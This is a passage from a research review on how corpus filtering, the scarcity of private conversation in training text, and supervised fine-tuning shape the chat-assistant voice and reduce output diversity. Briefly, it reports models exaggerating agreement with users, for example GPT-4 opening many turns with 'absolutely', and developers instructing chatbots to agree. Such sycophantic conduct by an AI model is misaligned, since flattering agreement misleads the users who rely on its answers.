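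The choice of filter greatly affects whether personal blogs are kept. Gopher's rules removed them less often than almost any other topic. A classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites put 21 per cent of them in its bottom tenth, a larger share than for any other topic. The small penalty for pronouns in school newspapers is therefore weak evidence that filters in general remove personal writing.

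### African American Language

Filters can also change which dialects a model sees. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. In "He be driving", for example, "be" marks something he does habitually. They ran a dialect classifier on 12 open corpora and found the variety in 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in 11 of them. In the twelfth, FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational text included as a baseline, the figure was 0.0009 per cent.

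These figures are rough. The researchers' classifier had learned the dialect from Twitter, and native speakers who checked a sample of the texts it found in the corpus C4 rejected more than half. Many of these were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts the annotators accepted, they thought 51 per cent were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Some were corporate social-media posts imitating the dialect. Song lyrics make up a noticeable part of the rest, so even the few examples a model sees may teach it little about ordinary speech.

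One early filter removed every page from C4 that contained a word on a banned list. It cut the corpus by about 8 per cent, from 395 million documents to 365 million. The number of documents that a classifier labelled African American Language fell by 37 per cent, from 447,032 to 280,604. The filter removed many texts that annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped, but the annotators hardly agreed with each other on those two judgements.

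Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, which use models to judge language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural African American speech better than tweets or lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online. The researchers therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. If they are right, looser filters alone wouldn't give models much more everyday African American Language.

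### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web crawls contain a lot of repeated boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech, and a model trained on all of it would be worse at most tasks. Burchell and colleagues found that models trained on the cleaned English HPLT corpus did considerably better on benchmarks than models trained on the uncleaned version.

Cleaning makes the corpus smaller as well as better, so a fair test needs to hold the amount of text constant. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues did this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), using a classifier Google had used for PaLM, its 2022 model. Removing the worst-scoring 27 per cent of C4 raised average results on question-answering tests by 1.2 per cent, while removing the best-scoring 27 per cent lowered them by 3.1 per cent. The scores evidently capture something useful, whatever social preferences they also reflect.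 The largest gain, 2.5 per cent, came from removing only the worst 9 per cent, so builders may not need to filter very strictly to get most of the benefit.

Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering increased models' toxic output, meaning text that is obscene, insulting or threatening. One reason may be that books score well on quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than most web pages. A separate toxicity filter reduced toxic output, but at its strictest setting it lowered question-answering results by 2.7 per cent and made models worse at recognising abuse. The quality classifier also gave low scores to biomedical and academic papers, which suggests that these filters do not always favour formal prose.

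### What current open corpora use

The GPT-3 filter and C4's word list are now mostly of historical interest. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dominant approach to model-based filtering since 2024 has followed FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu's builders asked a large language model to rate a sample of pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings, and ran it on the whole crawl, keeping pages that scored above a threshold. The main change from the GPT-3 filter is that the classifier learns from a model's ratings instead of a collection of reference texts, though some builders still train classifiers on examples such as Wikipedia and textbooks.

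Idahl and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu matches the next-best open dataset on MMLU with about an eighth of the training tokens. They also credit careful curation for Olmo 3 matching a Qwen 3 model of similar size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. FineWeb, the broader corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, uses simpler filtering rules. Its builders chose them by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing benchmark results.

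Filtering for "educational value" comes close to filtering for a register. According to its builders, FineWeb-Edu's filter favours education, history and science over entertainment, business and travel. Deas and colleagues found that African American Language is roughly thirty times rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb. A model that learns mostly from such text probably starts closer to the explanatory tone of a chat assistant, but these comparisons cover topic and dialect rather than register. Scoring the kept and rejected pages on Biber's dimensions would test directly whether the filter selects for register.

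Idahl and colleagues object that a single score hides too much. They checked 10,000 pages from each quality tier of Nemotron-CC, another large open corpus, and found heavily promotional pages even in the top tier. They propose a small model that labels each page on 18 properties, including reasoning and commercial bias, but have not yet shown that selecting text this way produces better models. HPLT 3.0, the successor to HPLT v2, includes register labels, so builders can now choose the mix of registers.

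### Machine-written text in recent crawls

Most pages in HPLT v2 predate ChatGPT, but newer crawls contain more text from language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI-text detectors on the pages and estimated the detectors' error rates from labelled texts and from crawls made before 2022, when almost no pages contained AI text. After correcting for those errors, they estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

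The least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, had the highest share of machine-written text, at 27.5 per cent. The most connected sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, had 11.6 per cent. English pages had more machine-written text than pages in other languages.

GPT-4o uses participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. If 24 per cent of a corpus were GPT-4o's prose and the rest were human, a base model that matched the corpus would use them at roughly twice the human rate (0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 5.3 ≈ 2). The real effect could be much smaller, because many of the pages contain only some edited text and other models have different habits.

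Quality filters could raise or lower the share of machine-written pages. A filter that favours well-known institutions would remove more machine-written pages than human ones, but one that favours clear explanation might remove more human ones. Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. Idahl and colleagues cite BeyondWeb, a project that reports 7.7 times faster training after systematically rephrasing documents.

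Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the style of newer ones. This is plausible, but they measured web pages, not the models trained on them. To study a related question, Longpre and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on crawls from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They found that the age of the text affected test results even after further training on up-to-date examples. Repeating this experiment with crawls from 2021 and 2026, and counting grammatical features instead of correct answers, would show how much of the chat register base models now pick up from the web.

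### Corpora that nobody outside can inspect

All the corpus measurements above come from public collections. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training text of GPT-4o or even of Llama 3, whose weights are public. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately because commercial developers seldom explain how they combine theirs.

A crawl is also only part of the training mix, and developers can weight the parts very differently. Longpre and colleagues list GPT-3's corpus as 82 per cent web text and 16 per cent books, with no separate share for dialogue. They list PaLM's as 50 per cent dialogue, a category that includes forums and social media as well as conversations, and only 28 per cent other web text. Two developers using the same public web could therefore produce base models whose typical prose is quite different. Outsiders don't know these proportions for current commercial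 models, or how much of the text is machine-written.

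## Norms of public speech, and the private talk missing from the training text

Most of the text in a web corpus is prose that somebody chose to publish, and people write differently when anyone may read it. Someone can write "He's done it again" to a sister and be understood, but on a public page they would have to explain who "he" is and what he did, and might hesitate to name him. Linguists and social scientists have studied these pressures for decades, and their theories help explain what a model can learn from published text.

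### Writing for strangers

In *Language style as audience design* (1984), the linguist Allan Bell proposed that a speaker's style is mainly a response to the audience. His best example, which he describes in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, is radio news in Auckland, where two public stations used the same newscasters in the same studios. One had a national audience of higher social status, and the other served the local community. Every newscaster's pronunciation changed between the two, with "writer" sounding like "rider" more often on the local station. According to Bell's *Leaving Home*, the national network also modelled its language on the BBC's, so its newscasters were following an institution's norms as well as addressing its listeners. The sociolinguist Nikolas Coupland objects that Bell settled on the audience by ruling out other explanations, and the effect of a station's house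 style is indeed hard to separate from that of its audience.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, which dates from 1978, deals with the risk of giving offence. People want others to approve of them and to leave them free to act, and requests, criticism and disagreement threaten both wishes. The theory treats the size of the threat as a sum:

$$W = D + P + R$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between the two people, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R$ is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. The larger the total, the more the speaker softens the wording. A speaker might say "Shut the window" to a brother but "Sorry, would you mind closing the window?" to a stranger on a train. People who post on a public page don't know most of their readers, and one reader may be an employer, so the theory predicts careful wording even for mild criticism.

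The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), compared social life to theatre, with a front region where people perform and a back region where they relax. Waiters who defer to customers in the dining room may mock them in the kitchen. The economist Timur Kuran drew a similar distinction for opinions. He called it "preference falsification" when social pressure leads people to publicly support what they privately dislike, and it can make an unpopular policy look popular. If an employee praises a reorganisation on the company's website and complains about it at dinner, a web crawler can copy only the praise.

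Published prose gives a model many examples of people explaining things tactfully to strangers. But writers with less reputation to protect, such as anonymous commenters, are under less pressure to be tactful, and public text also contains plenty of abuse.

### The argument from missing conversation

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer think the gap between published text and ordinary talk distorts what models learn. In their Guardian essay *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* (2026), they point out that models learn from writing and from scripted film and television, but have very little access to the unscripted conversations that make up most speech. The HPLT web corpus, for example, contains hardly any transcribed speech.

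Schneier and Palmer compare the problem to studying Rome through its surviving texts. Cicero wrote about 10 per cent of surviving Latin, but his work contains 70 per cent of surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", so readers have overestimated how much Romans in general cared about it. A model trained on one part of a society's language could be skewed in the same way.

Schneier and Palmer's main example is ChatGPT's answer to "I hate Beth!" It affirms the feeling, offers to listen and asks what is going on, at far greater length than a friend would. When the user asks "What's Beth's deal?!", ChatGPT gives a bulleted list of people Beth might be. The examples are recognisable, but they don't show that ChatGPT answers this way because its training text lacks private conversation. ChatGPT has also been through post-training, and Schneier and Palmer themselves say that developers instruct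 many chatbots to agree with users.

Schneier and Palmer also worry about the opposite, that people are crueller online than face to face. Arguments on the internet leave a permanent record, while the conversations in which people later make up are lost. On this view, models learn about people from their worst behaviour. The two worries are compatible, because a corpus can contain both press releases and flame wars. But the second is harder to test. Schneier and Palmer accept that chatbots don't imitate online aggression, but maintain that it still shapes their answers through "their rigid efforts to avoid it". If both rude and polite answers count as signs of the same influence, neither can be evidence against it.

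### Imitating a telephone call

If models lack practice in unscripted talk, they should imitate it badly. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, tested this with Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls in which American strangers discuss a set topic. For each of 200 calls, they had each model play both speakers in a new conversation, matched for topic and for the speakers' age, sex and education. Some prompts also told the model to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" to sound natural.

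| Conversations | Words per turn | "Uh-huh" per 100 words | "Oh" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human telephone calls | 14.0 | 1.03 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 52.7 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, told to use the markers | 56.4 | 0.12 | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.6 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to use the markers | 78.3 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Vicuna, told to use the markers | 16.7 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
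| Wayfarer, told to use the markers | 19.1 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The figures cover the main part of each conversation, after the greetings. "Uh-huh" is usually a backchannel, a short signal that the listener is following while the other person keeps the floor. In the human calls it often stood alone. Models rarely used it, and when they did, they often continued with a full turn instead of letting the other person keep talking.

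Instructions made the models use some markers more often but did not teach them where the markers go. When the researchers told Claude to use "oh", it began 77 per cent of its turns with it. "Okay" appeared in 83 per cent of human closings, where it helps both speakers agree that the call is ending, but almost never in the models' closings. The models also treated friendly phrases about talking again as real proposals, and in many cases the two simulated strangers arranged to meet.

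Two open models, Vicuna (tuned on chat conversations) and Wayfarer (tuned on role-play), wrote turns much closer to human length. This suggests that a model trained largely on public text can write short turns. But Mayor and colleagues had these two write each conversation in one go, whereas GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn per request. A request for a single turn looks more like a request for an answer, and may prompt the long, complete replies that chat models usually give.

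The models' conversations were unconvincing despite their short turns. Human judges who read excerpts of at least 400 words rated 64 per cent of the real ones as human, but only 29 per cent of the models'. Vicuna and Wayfarer did worst, at 18 and 16 per cent. With snippets of only four turns, judges rated 44 per cent of the real conversations and 38 per cent of the models' as human, a difference small enough to be chance.

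The models in this study are now old, and Mayor and colleagues acknowledge that better ones may do better. Long turns do occur in other settings. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B contribute at 199 moments when a person had spoken to guide a meeting. At a middle temperature setting, the model's contributions averaged 38.5 words, compared with 23.5 for the human ones. This model is small and dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

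### Checking that the other person has understood

People also acknowledge each other and clear up confusion when they type. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied typed chats from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. They gave GPT-3.5 each conversation up to a message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, and had it write that message instead. GPT-4 then labelled the messages that acknowledged what the other person had said, asked a follow-up question or requested clarification.

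On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than human ones to do any of these things. In the emotional support chats, 12.9 per cent of human messages only acknowledged the other person, compared with about 1 per cent of the model's. Follow-up questions made up 27.9 per cent of human messages and 10.8 per cent of the model's. Requests for clarification made up about 3 per cent of human messages and none of the model's. Part of the gap in acknowledgements comes from length, since a model that writes a paragraph every time can't produce a bare "I see".

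These people were typing, so the lack of transcribed speech can't be the whole explanation. Shaikh and colleagues looked for a cause in post-training by testing copies of Mistral 7B, an open model, saved at ten points during SFT and ten during DPO. They measured how well the model's acknowledgements and questions matched the places where people had used them. SFT made no clear difference, but more DPO made the match worse for all three kinds of message. DPO also changed how often the model used them, reducing follow-up questions from 20.0 to 16.0 per cent of messages but raising acknowledgements from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent, well above the human rate.

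The preference data may explain the fall in questions, which appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. A rater who sees a single exchange will often prefer a reply that gives an answer over one that asks a question, even where a good teacher would have asked. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more, its rate of follow-up questions rose to 42.3 per cent, far above the human rate, but their placement improved only slightly. Claude's "oh" in the simulated phone calls followed much the same pattern.

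### Adapting to the other speaker

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and grammar, which linguists call alignment or convergence. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) confirmed this for grammar in 650 Switchboard calls. Mayor and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude aligned too much. Neighbouring turns in their conversations were more alike in grammar and meaning than those in the human calls, and became more alike as the conversation went on, while the human turns did not. Exaggerated agreement probably contributed, since GPT-4 began 24 per cent of its turns with "absolutely" when given only the basic instructions.

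Turn length may account for much of the rest. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had base and tuned versions of eight Llama and Gemma models replace one speaker in existing dialogues. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) split some of these responses into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and counted how many of the previous speaker's rules reappeared.

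The tuned models repeated more of the grammatical rules than people did, and the base models were close to the human level. But a response with more grammatical structure has more chances to match any turn, and the tuned models' responses also overlapped more with unrelated turns from other conversations. The odds that a tuned model would repeat a given rule were 56 per cent higher overall than for its base version, but about 40 per cent lower among responses with the same amount of structure. Mayor and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because Vicuna and Wayfarer, whose turns were nearly as short as people's, also had nearly human levels of alignment.

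Blevins and colleagues measured other features, including response length, function words and vocabulary. Base models generally adapted to the conversation more than tuned ones, often more than the people they replaced. The main exception was names, which tuned models repeated too often. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and conversations written for English learners, so none was spontaneous. The results show that base models readily pick up the style of a dialogue, but not that they can talk like people on the telephone.

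Under Bell's theory, adaptation should depend on who is listening. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) simulated 1,270 conversations between people of different rank, such as a principal and a teacher. Most models adapted their style to the partner, but rank made less difference than it does among people.

### Models trained on speech

*Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) points out that a text chatbot waits for the user to finish before it replies, so it could not use backchannels such as "mm-hm" normally even if it had learned from many phone calls. Newer "full-duplex" voice models listen and speak at the same time, so they offer a better test of what conversational data can teach.

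The best training material records each speaker on a separate channel, but little of it exists. *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026) attributes the incoherent speech of models with believable timing to this shortage. In *Human-1*, Singh, Dhir and colleagues (2026) collected much more by recording 26,000 hours of unscripted Hindi conversation between 14,695 paid participants, and used it to adapt Moshi, an English full-duplex model. At the best temperature setting, the adapted model's conversations had 8.54 seconds of silence between speakers per minute, compared with 8.51 seconds in real conversations.

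On a benchmark that some of the researchers had helped to build, people produced about 4.7 backchannels a minute. Human-1 and the commercial assistant GPT Live produced about 6.6, and the Grok and Gemini assistants at most 0.6. Human-1's timing was only slightly closer to the human pattern than GPT Live's, which was the next closest, and neither was very close. Raters judged 85 per cent of Human-1's responses human-like in manner but only 53 per cent appropriate to the conversation.

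A developer may be able to get good timing without retraining a whole model on conversation. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) added a small component, trained on about 2,000 hours of English phone calls, that predicts when a backchannel should begin. Listeners rated the appropriateness of its backchannels at 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.34 for real backchannels and 3.77 for real ones moved to random places. In a separate benchmark, however, the modified model started talking during users' pauses more often than the original did.

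Text models can learn some features of conversation too. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 began to use backchannels and fillers after fine-tuning on dialogues that included the preceding context. The shortage of conversation in training text therefore seems to hold models back, and suitable data can fix part of the problem.

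But some developers don't want an assistant to talk like a person. *DuplexGen* (2026) describes a method for turning written dialogues into spoken ones for training. Its designers gave the simulated users a human-like rate of fillers such as "um" but kept such features rare in the assistant's turns so that it would deliver information clearly. A model trained on these dialogues would speak more smoothly than its users by design, however much real conversation was available.

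### What public text can explain

The norms of public writing can't produce the assistant voice on their own, or base models would have it too. In continuation tests, base models stay closer than chat models to the register of the human text they are given, and Blevins and colleagues' results point the same way for scripted dialogue. Public text can explain which registers a model has been trained on most. The web has many explanations written for strangers and few transcripts of phone calls, so a model will probably write a better help page than a phone call, whatever its later training.

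The missing conversations matter less for the default voice. Forums contain many short, informal answers to questions, so a chat model that replies with three paragraphs and a list was also trained on plenty of shorter replies. Mayor and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show how much of the failure on phone calls comes from missing data and how much from post-training. Comparing how base and chat versions of the same model continue unpublished call transcripts would help separate the two.

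A base model given only the question "Why hasn't my bread risen?" might continue with a forum reply, a page from a baking manual or more questions from a quiz. All of these are common on the web, and next-token prediction doesn't train the model to use one of them as its usual way of answering.

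## How example answers set the default voice

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model the usual way of answering that pretraining leaves open. For a request $q$ and an example answer made of tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the training reduces

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example, given the request and the answer so far.

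Suppose one request is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and the example answer reads:

> Great question! Red wine can be stubborn, but acting quickly makes a big difference. Here are some steps to try:
>
> 1. **Blot** the stain with a clean cloth.
> 2. **Cover** it with salt.
> 3. **Rinse** it in cold water.
>
> Remember to check the care label first!

The loss counts every token equally, whether in the compliment or the advice about salt. But the advice is relevant to few other requests, while the compliment, the numbered list and the closing reminder would fit thousands. If other example answers share these features, they all make the model more likely to produce them, and even a question about tax returns may soon get a compliment and a numbered list.

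SFT trains a model to repeat a habit about as often as it appears in the example answers. If 30 per cent of the answers open with "Great question!", the loss is lowest when the model gives that opening a probability of about 30 per cent. The sampling settings can then exaggerate the habit. A model that always picks the most probable token will use the phrase every time if no other opening is more common.

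### Who writes the answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes its training examples in unusual detail. The researchers tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer sites), 200 from the instruction site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the answers for the other 200 themselves.

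"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes how researchers tried to make every training answer sound like a helpful assistant. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers. They removed links and images but kept lists. They picked Reddit posts by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they kept a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

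These rules kept most of the web's short, personal replies out of the examples. The rule against "I" and "my" by itself moved the examples towards the informational end of Biber's Dimension 1. A few researchers' idea of how an assistant should sound shaped the model's register before any rater compared two answers.

Human judges rated the answers of LIMA, which was tuned on the small dataset, as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and usually preferred them to those of a similar model tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use when answering users. They called this the "superficial alignment hypothesis".

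### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had chat models answer 1,000 requests, with each model always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they gave each model's base version the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

The base model ranked the token the tuned model chose first in 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three in 92.2 per cent. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and the "Rem" of "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The two models differed most at the start of an answer.

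Two of the three chat models were fine-tuned with SFT only, while the third, Llama 2 Chat, also went through RLHF. Mostly the same words changed in all three, so a model can learn this part of the chat voice without preference tuning of its own.

It is easy to read too much into the 77.7 per cent figure, because the base model's input included the chat model's answer up to each token being predicted. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model will naturally continue like an assistant, so a few changed tokens at the start can set the register of everything that follows. The test also misses changes in probability that leave the top choice the same. For example, tuning could raise the probability of a participial clause from 5 to 25 per cent, making it much more common in sampled text, while another construction remained the most likely.

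Lin and colleagues also found that a base model can take on the voice without tuning. They gave it a system prompt and three example answers that affirmed the question, listed detailed points and ended with a friendly summary. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned versions in the researchers' evaluation.

### How the hypothesis has fared

Later work supports the claim about style better than the claim about abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned models on growing numbers of examples and sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small OLMo 2 model, where a little SFT taught the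 form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The format in the 2024 study was simple, such as splitting a problem into sub-questions and marking the final answer, so a whole register may take more examples to learn.

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared a Llama 3 model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one tuned on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the maths version 46.5 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA version's in 84.4 per cent of cases and the maths version's in 0.24 per cent. A wrong answer can evidently win a comparison on style, so LIMA's own results against GPT-4 are weaker evidence of ability.

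Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that critics and defenders have been using "knowledge" and "capabilities" in different senses. They propose measuring how much information a model needs in order to do a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

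Here $P$ is a program that can use the model's parameters $\theta$, and $C$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The program may contain training examples, a few new parameters or a prompt, so the definition covers both LIMA's method and Lin and colleagues'. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. But base models sometimes needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude. On this account, post-training makes a model's abilities much easier to use, even if the base model already had most of the information.

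*Represented but misread* found that post-training changed more than the wording of models' output. It also altered weights in their early layers and changed how they used a text to answer a question about it. "Superficial" therefore describes what users notice about the chat voice better than what happens inside the model.

### Answers written by other models

Writing good answers by hand is slow, so developers often have an existing chat model write them. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) studied how this changes the examples. They took requests from Stack Exchange and LIMA and compared three kinds of answer: the human answer, a chat model's rewrite that kept its meaning, and an answer the chat model wrote from scratch. They then tuned one base model on each kind of coding answer and a second base model on each kind of general answer.

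In these results, GPT-3.5 wrote the model answers. The spread is the standard deviation of a measure of vocabulary variety, so a lower figure means the answers are more alike.

| Training answers | Spread, coding | Spread, general | Coding problems solved at first attempt | Wins against GPT-4 on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24.2 | 20.5 | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 8.2 | 18.4 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
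| Written by GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 31.0% | 5.7% |

The model-written answers were more uniform than the human-written ones, especially for coding. The gap was smaller for general requests, perhaps because Zhou and colleagues had already chosen LIMA's answers for their consistent style. One human answer, on why FIFA opposed instant replays, opened with "There are a few fundamental considerations" and quoted its president. Both GPT-3.5 versions began "FIFA is against adding instant replay to the game" and joined their points with "Additionally".

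Models tuned on the more uniform answers did better. Another chat model judged the general answers and may have favored prose similar to its own, but the coding results came from running the programs. Uniformity did not make up for poor answers. Coding answers that a weaker Llama model wrote from scratch were very consistent but often wrong, and training on them gave no improvement over training on human answers. Developers who select examples for good results may therefore end up with a narrow style even if they don't want one.

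### How a style passes from one model to another

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote in the same fluent, confident and well-structured way but got more facts wrong. Their style became closer to ChatGPT's as the researchers added more of these answers.

The resemblance extends to grammar. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) looked at short sequences of parts of speech typical of each "teacher" model. "Students" trained on a teacher's answers reproduced its sequences more than other teachers' sequences, and recognisable patterns remained after the researchers removed formatting markers. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the students' answers and reasoning were also about as long as their teachers'. The strongest teacher in that paper, Kimi K3, produced the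 weakest student, so a developer can't assume that the best model writes the best examples.

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) tries to separate the teacher's skill from its style. The student and teacher take turns writing each answer. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the steps that need its ability. The hard part is deciding where each phrase should stop, since a word like "therefore" may be both a mannerism and a step in an argument.

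This kind of inheritance makes causes harder to find. The undated commentary *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that even models without RLHF imitate ChatGPT, because so many developers use its outputs. Suppose raters' choices made a phrase common in ChatGPT's answers, and a new model then trains on those answers. The phrase will first appear in the new model's checkpoints after SFT, although preference tuning of the older model originally made it common.

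### Three lines of training from one base model

Uniform examples might also make a model's answers to the same request more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested this on the three post-training lines that branch from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. They sampled 16 answers to each request from 13 checkpoints, on 15 tasks including maths, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions about values.

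They used four measures of variety. The first counts distinct word sequences. The second turns each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between pairs. The third uses a classifier to check whether answers contradict or imply each other, and the fourth, the Vendi score, estimates how many effectively different answers there are among the 16. On the second measure, the average changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, were:

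| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of data affects when in training a model's answers lose variety. Examples from only two models give the Think line a narrow set of answers to imitate, which leaves DPO little variety to remove.

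The main confound is that Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 per cent. Instruct then regained about 40 per cent of that loss, leaving it 38 per cent below the base model. The broader data may have caused the recovery, but retraining a narrowed model on almost anything new might have had a similar effect. The two sets of examples also differ in content as well as in the number of teachers. A cleaner test would train both models from the base model on the same requests, with answers from two teachers for one model and from many for the other.

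The answers became less varied in meaning but not in wording. Across all tasks, the 16 answers included the equivalent of about 3.4 effectively different ones for the base model and 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models, while the number of distinct word sequences held steady or rose. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Stories with different wording can still all have the register of a chat model.

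When the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning, accuracy fell on many tasks but variety did not recover, so the reasoning step was not responsible for the loss of variety. Some of the loss was useful, because base models' answers vary partly by containing different mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the drop remained on one programming test, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think.

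### Is preference tuning to blame?

Earlier work had attributed more of the loss of variety to preference tuning. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and found that the RLHF version's outputs for the same input were substantially less varied. On some measures, its outputs for different inputs were also more alike.

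The source of the examples may explain part of the disagreement. For summarising, Kirk and colleagues' SFT model learned from summaries that accompanied real Reddit posts, so its outputs were probably still varied before RLHF. For following instructions, it learned from the answers of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had already been trained with RLHF. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF on that task. If the example answers were already uniform, SFT could have reduced the model's variety before RLHF began.

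Other comparisons of training stages also find an early loss of variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended questions were already strikingly similar after SFT. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) estimated how many likely continuations a model has at each point. The figure was 2.35 after SFT. DPO lowered it to 2.17, and the reinforcement learning method used in most early RLHF lowered it to 2.19. But the stage with the largest effect varied with the training recipe and model size.

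Skobelev and colleagues question whether narrowing is inevitable. They divide the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two of them agree half the time. If a model says yes 90 per cent of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the ratio is 0.82/0.5 = 1.64. A model is too uniform if its ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

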